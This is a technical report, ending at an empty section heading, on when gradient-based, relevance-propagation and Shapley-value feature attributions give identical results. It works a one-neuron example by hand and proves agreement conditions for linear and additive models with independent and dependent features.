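# When gradient, relevance and Shapley attributions give the same answer

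## The attribution methods, and what it means for them to agree

Attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's output among the features of the input that produced it. The features might be the pixels of a retinal photograph that a network grades for diabetic eye disease, or the income, age and so on that a credit model uses. For one photograph or one applicant, the method returns one number per feature, which is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. People usually view the numbers as a bar chart or, for images, a heat map.

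Some attribution methods use the model's derivatives, some pass the output backwards through a neural network layer by layer, and some switch features off and record how the output changes. On certain models, they still return exactly the same numbers. It is a mathematical question which models and settings produce this agreement, and the answer often depends on details of the definitions.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model of the capital a person will own in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. But if the person put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second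 contributes 10,000. Each contribution is the coefficient multiplied by the amount invested. Attribution explains where the total came from, so the derivative-based formulas below multiply some kind of slope by a feature's value, or by the change in its value.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

The model is a function $f$ that takes features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number (for a classifier, the score of one class). An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, where $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the output $f(x)$.

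The investment example implicitly compares the person's choices with investing nothing. That comparison point is the baseline, written $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline, on the grounds that people blame a cause by imagining the same situation without it. Most networks can't leave a feature out, so an actual input has to represent its absence. They suggest a black image for pictures and an all-zero embedding (the list of numbers that encodes a word) for text. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, got sensible results from the average frequencies of the four letters and from shuffled copies of the sequence.

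The usual baseline is zero, but the resulting attributions can depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. If men are coded as 0, a zero baseline gives a man's gender an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep every prediction the same, his gender gets an attribution of −10. Using the feature means as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, although no person in the data has the mean value for gender.

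A method has completeness when its attributions always add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The same property is called "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT literature and "efficiency" in game theory. For methods that compare the input with a distribution of baselines, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) replaces $f(x')$ with the average output over the distribution. A looser usage calls attributions complete if they add up to $f(x)$ itself. The two usages match only when the output at the baseline is zero.

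### One neuron to try them on

A neural network is built from neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias term, and sends the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The following neuron is small enough to work by hand and still separates most of the methods:

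$$f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1), \qquad \text{input } (1, 1), \qquad \text{baseline } (0, 0).$$

The function has weights 2 and 1 and bias −1. Most of the analysis uses four of its values: $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(1,0) = 1$, $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(1,1) = 2$. The attributions from a complete method must therefore sum to 2.

### Methods that use derivatives

**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to it, at the input:

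$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

At (1, 1) the neuron is active and its derivatives equal its weights, so the attributions are (2, 1). They sum to 3, which is 1 too high, because gradient times input implicitly uses a zero baseline and gets the neuron's output there wrong. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) derives the method by replacing the function with its tangent at $x$, following the tangent to zero, and ignoring the approximation error. Here the tangent is $2a + b - 1$, which equals −1 at the origin, whereas the neuron outputs 0.

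A single derivative can also miss an effect altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input:

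$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the change in the function's value. For the example neuron, the weighted sum is $3t - 1$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path. The neuron is off for the first third of the path, with derivatives (0, 0), and on for the rest, with derivatives (2, 1). The average derivatives are 4/3 and 2/3, and since both features move by 1, these are also the attributions. They sum to 2, which is the change in the neuron's output.

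On a real network, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they advise users to check the sum of the attributions against the change in output. Two runs of integrated gradients can therefore differ slightly for numerical reasons, and the proofs don't cover these differences.

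### Methods that pass the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015, when Bach and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It begins with the output, calls that number the relevance of the output neuron, and shares it among the neurons of the layer below. Those neurons share what they received in the same way, until everything has reached the input. The version that matters for the proofs is **epsilon-LRP**. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$, then input $i$ receives

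$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_{k} x_k w_{kj}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. In the example, the relevance to distribute and the denominator are both 2, so with a negligible $\epsilon$ the attributions are (2, 1).

Again the sum is 3. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) explains the discrepancy by treating the bias as one more input neuron, fixed at 1. That neuron receives its own share of the relevance, here −1, and the share stays there because nothing lies below it. When the bias neuron is included, the relevance sums to the output, 2.

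Papers differ in how they write this rule. Koenen and Wright include the bias in the denominator, as does *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which describes the LRP toolbox Zennit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, gives the basic rule without a bias and describes LRP as complete by construction. On the example neuron, leaving out the bias makes the denominator 3 and the attributions (4/3, 2/3), the same as integrated gradients. The two methods don't match for every bias. With a bias of +1 instead of −1, the output is 4 at the input and 1 at the baseline, so integrated gradients gives (2, 1), while the rule without a bias gives (8/3, 4/3). The attributions from the rule without a bias sum to 4, so they are complete only in the looser sense. From here on, epsilon-LRP means the rule with the bias in the denominator.

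Any exact equality involving epsilon-LRP also assumes that $\epsilon$ is small enough to neglect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule with $\epsilon = 0.1$ at every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, and notes that a value this large damps the relevance passing through weakly driven neurons. In the one-neuron example, this value shrinks the relevances from (2, 1) to about (1.90, 0.95).

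**DeepLIFT** also works backwards, but it distributes the difference between the output and the output at a baseline. The user runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and records the change $\Delta$ at every neuron. Each step of the network then gets a multiplier. For a weighted sum the multipliers are the weights. For an activation function that turns $z$ into $y$, the Rescale rule of Shrikumar and colleagues uses

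$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z},$$

or the ordinary derivative when $\Delta z$ is too close to zero to divide by. Multipliers combine by the same chain rule as derivatives, and the attribution of a feature is its change from the baseline times its overall multiplier. (DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Here the name always refers to Rescale.)

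In the example, the weighted sum goes from −1 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier of the ReLU is 2/3 and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3). The bias receives no attribution because it is the same in both runs. Shrikumar and colleagues show the benefit of this with a neuron whose bias is −10. As its single input rises just past 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives only the amount by which the input exceeds 10, which is the actual output.

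DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, and it is complete in networks made of weighted sums and one-input activation functions. Multiplying neurons together breaks completeness. Ancona and colleagues give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as a counterexample. The function equals 2 at (3, 1), but if the product step keeps its ordinary derivative, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline attributes 2 to each feature, for a total of 4.

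### Methods that switch features off

**Occlusion** of one feature puts that feature back to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and takes the drop in output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i').$$

For the example neuron, this gives $2 - f(0,1) = 2$ and $2 - f(1,0) = 1$, the same (2, 1) as gradient times input. The method measures each feature with the other fully present, and it does not guarantee that the results sum to the output.

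Shapley values repair this by averaging. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the value of the game when only the members in the set $S$ take part. Put the members in some order, let them join one at a time, and credit each with the change in $v$ on joining. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders. Equivalently, with $N$ the set of all $n$ members,

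$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

For a model, the members are features, and we have to define the output "with only the features in $S$". There are three common definitions, and we use Chen and colleagues' names for them.

The **baseline Shapley value** sets absent features to their baseline values, so $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. In the example, $a$ adds 1 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, while $b$ adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (3/2, 1/2), which sum to 2 but match neither integrated gradients nor occlusion.

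The **marginal Shapley value** draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features that are present, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. It equals the average of the baseline Shapley values over every baseline in the data. The **conditional Shapley value** draws the absent features only from cases that agree with the present ones, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. It can differ from the marginal value when features depend on one another. Suppose half the data sit at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average output is 1, so a complete method distributes $2 - 1 = 1$ between the features. The marginal value is the average of (3/2, 1/2) and (0, 0), which is (3/4, 1/4). For the conditional value, knowing either feature determines the other and raises the expected output to 2, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2).

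The label "SHAP" covers both. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, first defined it with conditional expectations and then suggested the marginal kind because conditional expectations are hard to estimate. The theorem usually cited in favour of Shapley values is that only one method satisfies a certain list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this theorem applies to a given $v$ and doesn't determine which $v$ to use. A claim that a method "equals SHAP" therefore means little unless $v$ is specified.

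| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | function |
| Epsilon-LRP | 2 | 1 | 3 | function and wiring |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 | function |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | function |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | function and wiring |
| Baseline Shapley | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 | function |
| Marginal Shapley (two-point data) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | function and data |
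| Conditional Shapley (two-point data) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | function and data |

### Three senses of "coincide"

In this report, two methods coincide only if they give identical numbers. Integrated gradients gives exactly two thirds of gradient times input in the table, so the two don't coincide, even though they rank the features the same way and their heat maps would look the same if scaled to a common maximum. Some papers use a looser standard. Shrikumar and colleagues, for example, describe the original LRP rules as equal to gradient times input "within a scaling factor".

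Even with identical numbers, the claim comes in three strengths.

The weakest form of agreement is at a single input. Occlusion and gradient times input agree at (1, 1) because the neuron stays active when either feature is set to zero. At (1/2, 1/2), where the output is 1/2, setting either feature to zero switches the neuron off. Occlusion then gives (1/2, 1/2), while gradient times input and epsilon-LRP both give (1, 1/2).

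The next kind of agreement holds at every input, but for one fixed baseline. Without its bias, the neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b)$. Along a straight line from the origin, it is either on the whole way or off the whole way, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input wherever the derivative exists. The equality depends on the zero baseline. From the baseline (−1, 0) to the input (1, 1), the weighted sum runs from −2 to 3, and the neuron is on for three fifths of the line. Integrated gradients therefore gives (12/5, 3/5). The natural counterpart of gradient times input, which multiplies the derivative by the change from the baseline, gives (4, 1).

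The strongest claim is that two methods agree for every pair of input and baseline. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree this way on any single neuron with an ordinary activation function, with or without a bias. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the weighted sum $z$ changes at a constant rate, so the average derivative of the activation equals the change in its output divided by the change in $z$, which is DeepLIFT's multiplier.

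Published statements of equivalence often don't specify which strength of agreement they mean. Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP are a special case because they have no baseline for the user to vary. Agreement at any of the three strengths doesn't show that the shared numbers are right. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of model, integrated gradients and SHAP can both be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds when a feature changes.

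### The function and the wiring

Two networks can compute the same function with different arrangements of neurons. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion use only the function's values or derivatives, so they give both networks the same attributions. Shapley values are also the same for both networks, given the same baseline or data. Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT use values from inside the network, so their attributions for the two networks can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call independence from the arrangement "implementation invariance". They worry about methods that lack it because training may produce one arrangement or the other depending only on its random start.

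Their example is this pair of networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted after the first ReLU or before it. They compute the same function, because the order makes no difference when $x_1$ is at least 1, and both output 0 when $x_1$ is less than 1. At the input (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1 and integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2) for both. DeepLIFT also gives (3/2, −1/2) for $f$. For $g$, the inner ReLU's output goes from 0 to 2 while its input goes from −1 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). Whether DeepLIFT agrees with integrated gradients at this input therefore depends on how the network computes the function, not only on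 the function itself.

Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP as a second method that treats the two networks differently, but whether it does depends on the convention for the bias. LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks when the denominator includes the bias. Without the bias there, it gives (3/2, −1/2) and (2, −1), the same as DeepLIFT.

Epsilon-LRP does depend in general on how a function is implemented as a network, but showing this requires a different activation function. The sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, can also be written as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$. At $x = 2$ both equal about 0.88. In a network with one sigmoid neuron, epsilon-LRP assigns all 0.88 to $x$. In a network that uses a tanh neuron and then adds a bias of 1/2, it assigns 0.50 to the bias and 0.38 to $x$. This fits the claim in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that LRP is implementation-invariant only for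 its standard rules on particular families of architecture.

The dependence on wiring comes from working layer by layer, and a method that otherwise lacks it can acquire it this way. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT is integrated gradients applied to one layer at a time, whereas integrated gradients applied to the whole function does not depend on wiring. Shapley values also become dependent on wiring when they are computed in stages. Deep SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), computes them for each part of a network and chains the results. Sundararajan and Najmi try this on the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the shares of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first,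 they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The baseline Shapley values for the whole product are 1/3 each.

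## Proofs for linear and additive models, with independent and dependent features

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i.$$

On this model, integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and the baseline Shapley value all return the weight times the feature's change from the baseline,

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i'),$$

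and they do so for every input and every baseline.

The methods agree because a linear function has a constant slope in each feature. Integrated gradients averages the derivative with respect to $x_i$ along a line, and this derivative is $w_i$ at every point, so the average is $w_i$. Occlusion subtracts two outputs that differ only in feature $i$, so the constant and all the other terms cancel. The same terms cancel in the baseline Shapley value, whichever other features have already been switched from baseline to input values. Feature $i$ therefore makes the same contribution in every order, and that contribution is its Shapley value. DeepLIFT's multipliers for a weighted sum are the weights, and chaining them through the layers gives $w_i$.

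The argument for DeepLIFT assumes that every step of the network is linear, not only its overall function. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same function with different wiring. If their outputs are $p(a,b)$ and $q(a,b)$, then a larger network that computes $a + p(a,b) - q(a,b)$ always outputs $a$. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (3/2, −1/2) for $p$ and (2, −1) for $q$, so it gives (5/2, 1/2) for the larger network. Integrated gradients gives (3, 0) for the larger network.

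Gradient times input returns $w_i x_i$, whatever baseline the other methods use. Epsilon-LRP returns the same on a linear network. Each hidden neuron's relevance is its value times its total weight in the output, and the rule then divides by that value, so only the weights and the feature's value remain. Both methods differ from the others by $w_i x_i'$ and agree with them only if the baseline is zero for every feature that the model uses. With any other baseline, the user can subtract the baseline from each feature and adjust the constant to keep the predictions the same. The new baseline is then zero, and all the methods agree.

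In the investment example, $1.05a + 10b$ at $a = 100{,}000$ and $b = 1{,}000$, the attributions from a zero baseline are the two terms, 105,000 and 10,000. (Ancona and colleagues misprint the second as 1,000.) They call these products global attributions and the gradients alone local attributions. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, rank the two investments in the opposite order. If the baseline is instead a typical investor who put in 40,000 and 2,000, the attributions become 63,000 and −10,000. The second is negative because 1,000 is less than the typical investment of 2,000. Gradient times input still gives 105,000 and 10,000.

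### Predicting what happens when features are removed

On a linear model, setting any group of features to zero lowers the output by the sum of their $w_i x_i$, so the attributions also give the effect of removing several features together. Ancona and colleagues define this as a property called Sensitivity-n, which holds when the attributions of every group of $n$ features add up to the drop in output from setting all $n$ to zero. Completeness with a zero baseline is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. Occlusion satisfies the case $n = 1$ by definition.

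Their Proposition 4 concerns gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion. It claims that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the inputs of the task, and that all of them are then equivalent. (They also measure how nearly real networks meet the condition.) The "if" part is the sum above. For the "only if" part, suppose that a method satisfies the property for one feature and for two. The effect of removing features $i$ and $j$ together must then equal the sum of the effects of removing each alone:

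$$f(x) - f(x_{i,j=0}) = \big[f(x) - f(x_{i=0})\big] + \big[f(x) - f(x_{j=0})\big].$$

Some nonlinear models satisfy this equation for every pair of features, although Ancona and colleagues assert that none do. One example is $a^2 + b^2$. At (2, 3), removing $a$ lowers the output by 4, removing $b$ lowers it by 9 and removing both lowers it by 13, so the occlusion attributions (4, 9) add up to the correct drop for every removal. The equation rules out interactions between features, but a model without interactions can still be nonlinear in each feature. With two features, rearranging the equation gives $f(a,b) = f(a,0) + f(0,b) - f(0,0)$, which is an additive model.

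Gradient times input fails on $a^2 + b^2$, where it gives (8, 18), so requiring all five methods to pass excludes more models than the equation alone. It doesn't exclude every nonlinear model, though. On $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, which has a kink at zero, all five methods give $(\mathrm{ReLU}(a), \mathrm{ReLU}(b))$ from a zero baseline and correctly predict the effect of every removal.

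### Additive models

An additive model has the form $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$, where each $g_i$ can be any function of its one feature. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that additivity, the dummy axiom and completeness together uniquely determine the attributions for these models. Additivity requires that the attributions for a sum of two functions equal the sum of the attributions for each. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on. Completeness is part of their definition of attribution.

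The proof takes three steps. By additivity, the attribution of feature $i$ in $f$ is the sum of its attributions in $g_1, \dots, g_n$. By the dummy axiom, its attribution is zero in every part except $g_i$. All the other features have zero attribution in $g_i$ for the same reason, so by completeness feature $i$ takes the whole change in that part:

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i').$$

Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value have all three properties, so they must agree. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) state this as their first result in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, for parts that have derivatives. Occlusion isn't complete in general, but replacing one feature in an additive model changes only that feature's part, so occlusion gives the same formula. DeepLIFT also agrees if the network computes each $g_i$ on a separate branch of weighted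 sums and one-input activations, because it is complete on each branch and each branch has only one input feature.

The condition about derivatives matters for models with jumps. Suppose a credit score rises by 20 points at age 25 and doesn't otherwise depend on age. With a baseline age of 20 and an applicant aged 30, the baseline Shapley value and occlusion both attribute 20 points to age. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so integrated gradients computed from the derivatives attributes nothing to age. A decision tree's output changes only in such jumps, and Feng and colleagues recommend the baseline Shapley value for tabular data partly for this reason.

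Gradient times input obeys additivity and the dummy axiom but lacks completeness, so the proof doesn't cover it. Its attribution on an additive model is $x_i\,g_i'(x_i)$. For a squared feature this is $2x_i^2$, twice the amount that the other methods give from a zero baseline, and for a cubed feature it is three times the amount. It agrees with them at every input only if

$$x\,g_i'(x) = g_i(x) - g_i(0)$$

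for all $x$. Dividing by $x$ shows what the condition means: the slope of the curve at $x$ equals the slope of the straight line from the curve's value at zero to its value at $x$. If the two slopes are equal at every point, the slope of that line can never change, so $g_i$ is straight on each side of zero. It may have a different slope on each side, as ReLU and the absolute value do.

A network trained on data from an additive function won't usually be exactly additive itself. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples from

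$$\max(0, x_1) + x_2^3 + e^{-2x_3} + \frac{1}{1+|x_4|} + \sqrt{|x_5|}$$

with added noise, and fitted ReLU networks to them. On the true function, integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value are identical. On the fitted networks, at 100 random inputs and with the midpoint of the features' range as baseline, the two differed, most for the first three features and least for $x_4$. They judge the differences "not substantial", which is a reading of histograms from a single simulated function.

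### Baselines from the data

The marginal Shapley value averages the baseline Shapley value over baselines drawn from the data. For a linear model this means averaging $w_i(x_i - X_i)$ over the data, where $X_i$ is the feature's value in a random case, so

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]).$$

Only feature $i$ appears in this average, so its correlations with other features can't affect the result. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for linear models without assuming independence. Gradient times input matches it only if the features are centred, in the usual statistical sense of having mean zero.

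For an additive model, the same reasoning gives $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, again without assuming independence. But using the mean as the baseline is no longer equivalent to averaging over baselines. Consider $g(x) = x^2$ for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, at $x = 1$. With the mean as baseline, the attribution is $1 - 0 = 1$, while the marginal Shapley value is $1 - \mathbb{E}[X^2] = 1 - 1 = 0$.

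Independence comes in with the conditional Shapley value, which draws the absent features from cases that match the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi prove in their Lemma 4.8 that if the features are independent, the marginal and conditional values coincide for any model, linear or not. The proof compares the two definitions of the output when only the features in $S$ are present:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

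The first equality holds because the features are independent, so learning the values in $S$ doesn't change the distribution of the other features. Since the two versions of $v(S)$ match for every $S$, the Shapley values match too.

The features must be independent in the original data. Shuffling each column separately and computing conditional values on the result doesn't give the same equality. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the product $ab$, when half the data are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average output is 1/2 before shuffling and 1/4 after, so the attributions at (1, 1) must sum to 1/2 before shuffling and 3/4 after. For an additive model, shuffling would preserve the equality, because the marginal values depend only on each feature's own distribution.

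For linear models, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from conditional expectations. It replaces them with marginal ones by assuming independent features, then replaces the average output with the output at the average features by assuming linearity. Its Corollary 1 gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ for each feature, as above. The corollary also gives the model's constant $c$ as the starting value to which the attributions are added, which is correct only if the weighted feature means sum to zero. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proves the same formula for conditional values with independent features and gives the correct starting value, the average prediction $c + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$. If the typical investor above is the average one, the correct starting value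 is 62,000 dollars, whereas Corollary 1 gives 0.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the independent case to linear models with several outputs. With independent Gaussian inputs, each feature's attribution again depends only on that feature's value.

### When features depend on one another

Let the model be $f(a,b) = a$, and let $a$ and $b$ be Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. For such features, the expected value of one given the other is 0.8 times the other. At the input (1, 1), the two kinds of Shapley value start from these outputs:

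| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal outputs, $a$ adds 1 in either order and $b$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the conditional outputs, $a$ adds 1 if it joins first but only 0.2 if it joins second, which averages to 0.6. Feature $b$ adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, which averages to 0.4. The model never uses $b$, but $b$ gets a conditional attribution because it predicts $a$ quite well.

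For any linear model $w_a a + w_b b$ of these two features, with correlation $\rho$, the same calculation gives

$$\phi_a = w_a a + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_b a - w_a b), \qquad \phi_b = w_b b - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_b a - w_a b).$$

The correlation shifts credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. Chen, Janizek and colleagues examine the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, their attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and $x_1$ stays independent, the formula gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) also derives, for a linear model of three variables, that the conditional values change with the correlation while the marginal values are always weight times value.

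*Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that marginal and conditional values coincide only when the features are mutually independent. That is right if the equality must hold for every model, but for a linear model it is enough that knowing some features doesn't change the averages of the others. For example, suppose the data lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin. The features are dependent, because knowing $a$ leaves only two possible values for $b$. But those two values average to zero, which is also the overall average of $b$, so a linear model's marginal and conditional values are identical. Marginal and conditional values can also agree at single inputs by coincidence, as they do in the formula above whenever $w_b a = w_a b$.

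The credit for an unused feature looks like a breach of the dummy axiom, which Shapley values supposedly satisfy. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, resolve the puzzle with a version of the example in which two binary features are always equal. The axiom applies to the game $v$, and in the conditional game learning $b$ really does change the expected output. It therefore doesn't protect features that are irrelevant to $f$. Conditional values keep additivity and completeness but lose the dummy axiom for the model, so the uniqueness proof for additive models doesn't apply to them. (Sundararajan and Najmi report that additivity fails too, but their example computes the separate attributions with one feature in the game and the combined attributions with two.)

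### The dispute over which value to use

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, and we can change one input while holding the others fixed, even if the quantities they represent are dependent in the world. The expected output after such a change is the marginal expectation. On this view, estimating conditional expectations to make SHAP "more accurate" makes it worse.

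Aas and colleagues try to estimate the conditional value, and they warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. The usual argument for conditional values is that marginal values require the model's output on combinations of features that never occur, such as a pregnant man. This is a serious concern for a flexible model, whose behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary. It matters much less for a linear or additive model, because the output for an impossible combination is just a sum of terms that the model also uses for ordinary cases. The remaining disagreement for these models is about whether an attribution should include what one feature reveals about another.

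Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They support the claim about marginal values with a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. Setting an applicant's features to their means lowered the predicted log odds of default much faster in the order given by marginal values than in the order given by conditional values. This result nearly restates the formula for marginal values, since the log odds are linear in the features and moving feature $i$ to its mean lowers them by exactly $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$.

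In their second, more informative experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others, to predict the response. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because genes that the Lasso had dropped also received credit under conditional values. As another remedy, they tried an Elastic Net, a linear model whose training spreads weight across correlated features, and found that marginal values then spread credit across those features too.

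Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features a model doesn't use, which can help or mislead an audit for bias. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. When they included the index among the features to explain, it received credit. They suggest using this to detect models that rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi, however, warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it ignores. Their linear model of diabetes progression uses three of ten features, but the other seven also had nonzero conditional values.

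The conditional distribution is also usually unknown, and estimating it by counting matching cases fails when features are continuous. If none of a patient's exact values occurs in any other record, any one of them identifies that patient. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same attribution, whatever its weight. Estimation is easier for linear models because, as Aas and colleagues show, they require only the conditional means of the absent features, not their whole distribution.

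*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) divides each attribution into a direct part and a part that comes through dependent features. In the example with correlation 0.8, all of $b$'s 0.4 must belong to the second part, since the function ignores $b$. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes passing credit between features only where one influences another in the real world, which requires causal knowledge that neither the model nor the correlations provide.

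Recent papers disagree about whether the conditional or the marginal Shapley value is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional value standard and estimates it with large models pretrained for tabular data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to marginal values and argues that these inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. It develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure of importance across a population. On a linear model, the marginal default gives $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ however strongly the features are correlated, so it matches integrated gradients from the mean baseline.

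## Proofs for products of features: the exact boundary between integrated gradients and Shapley values

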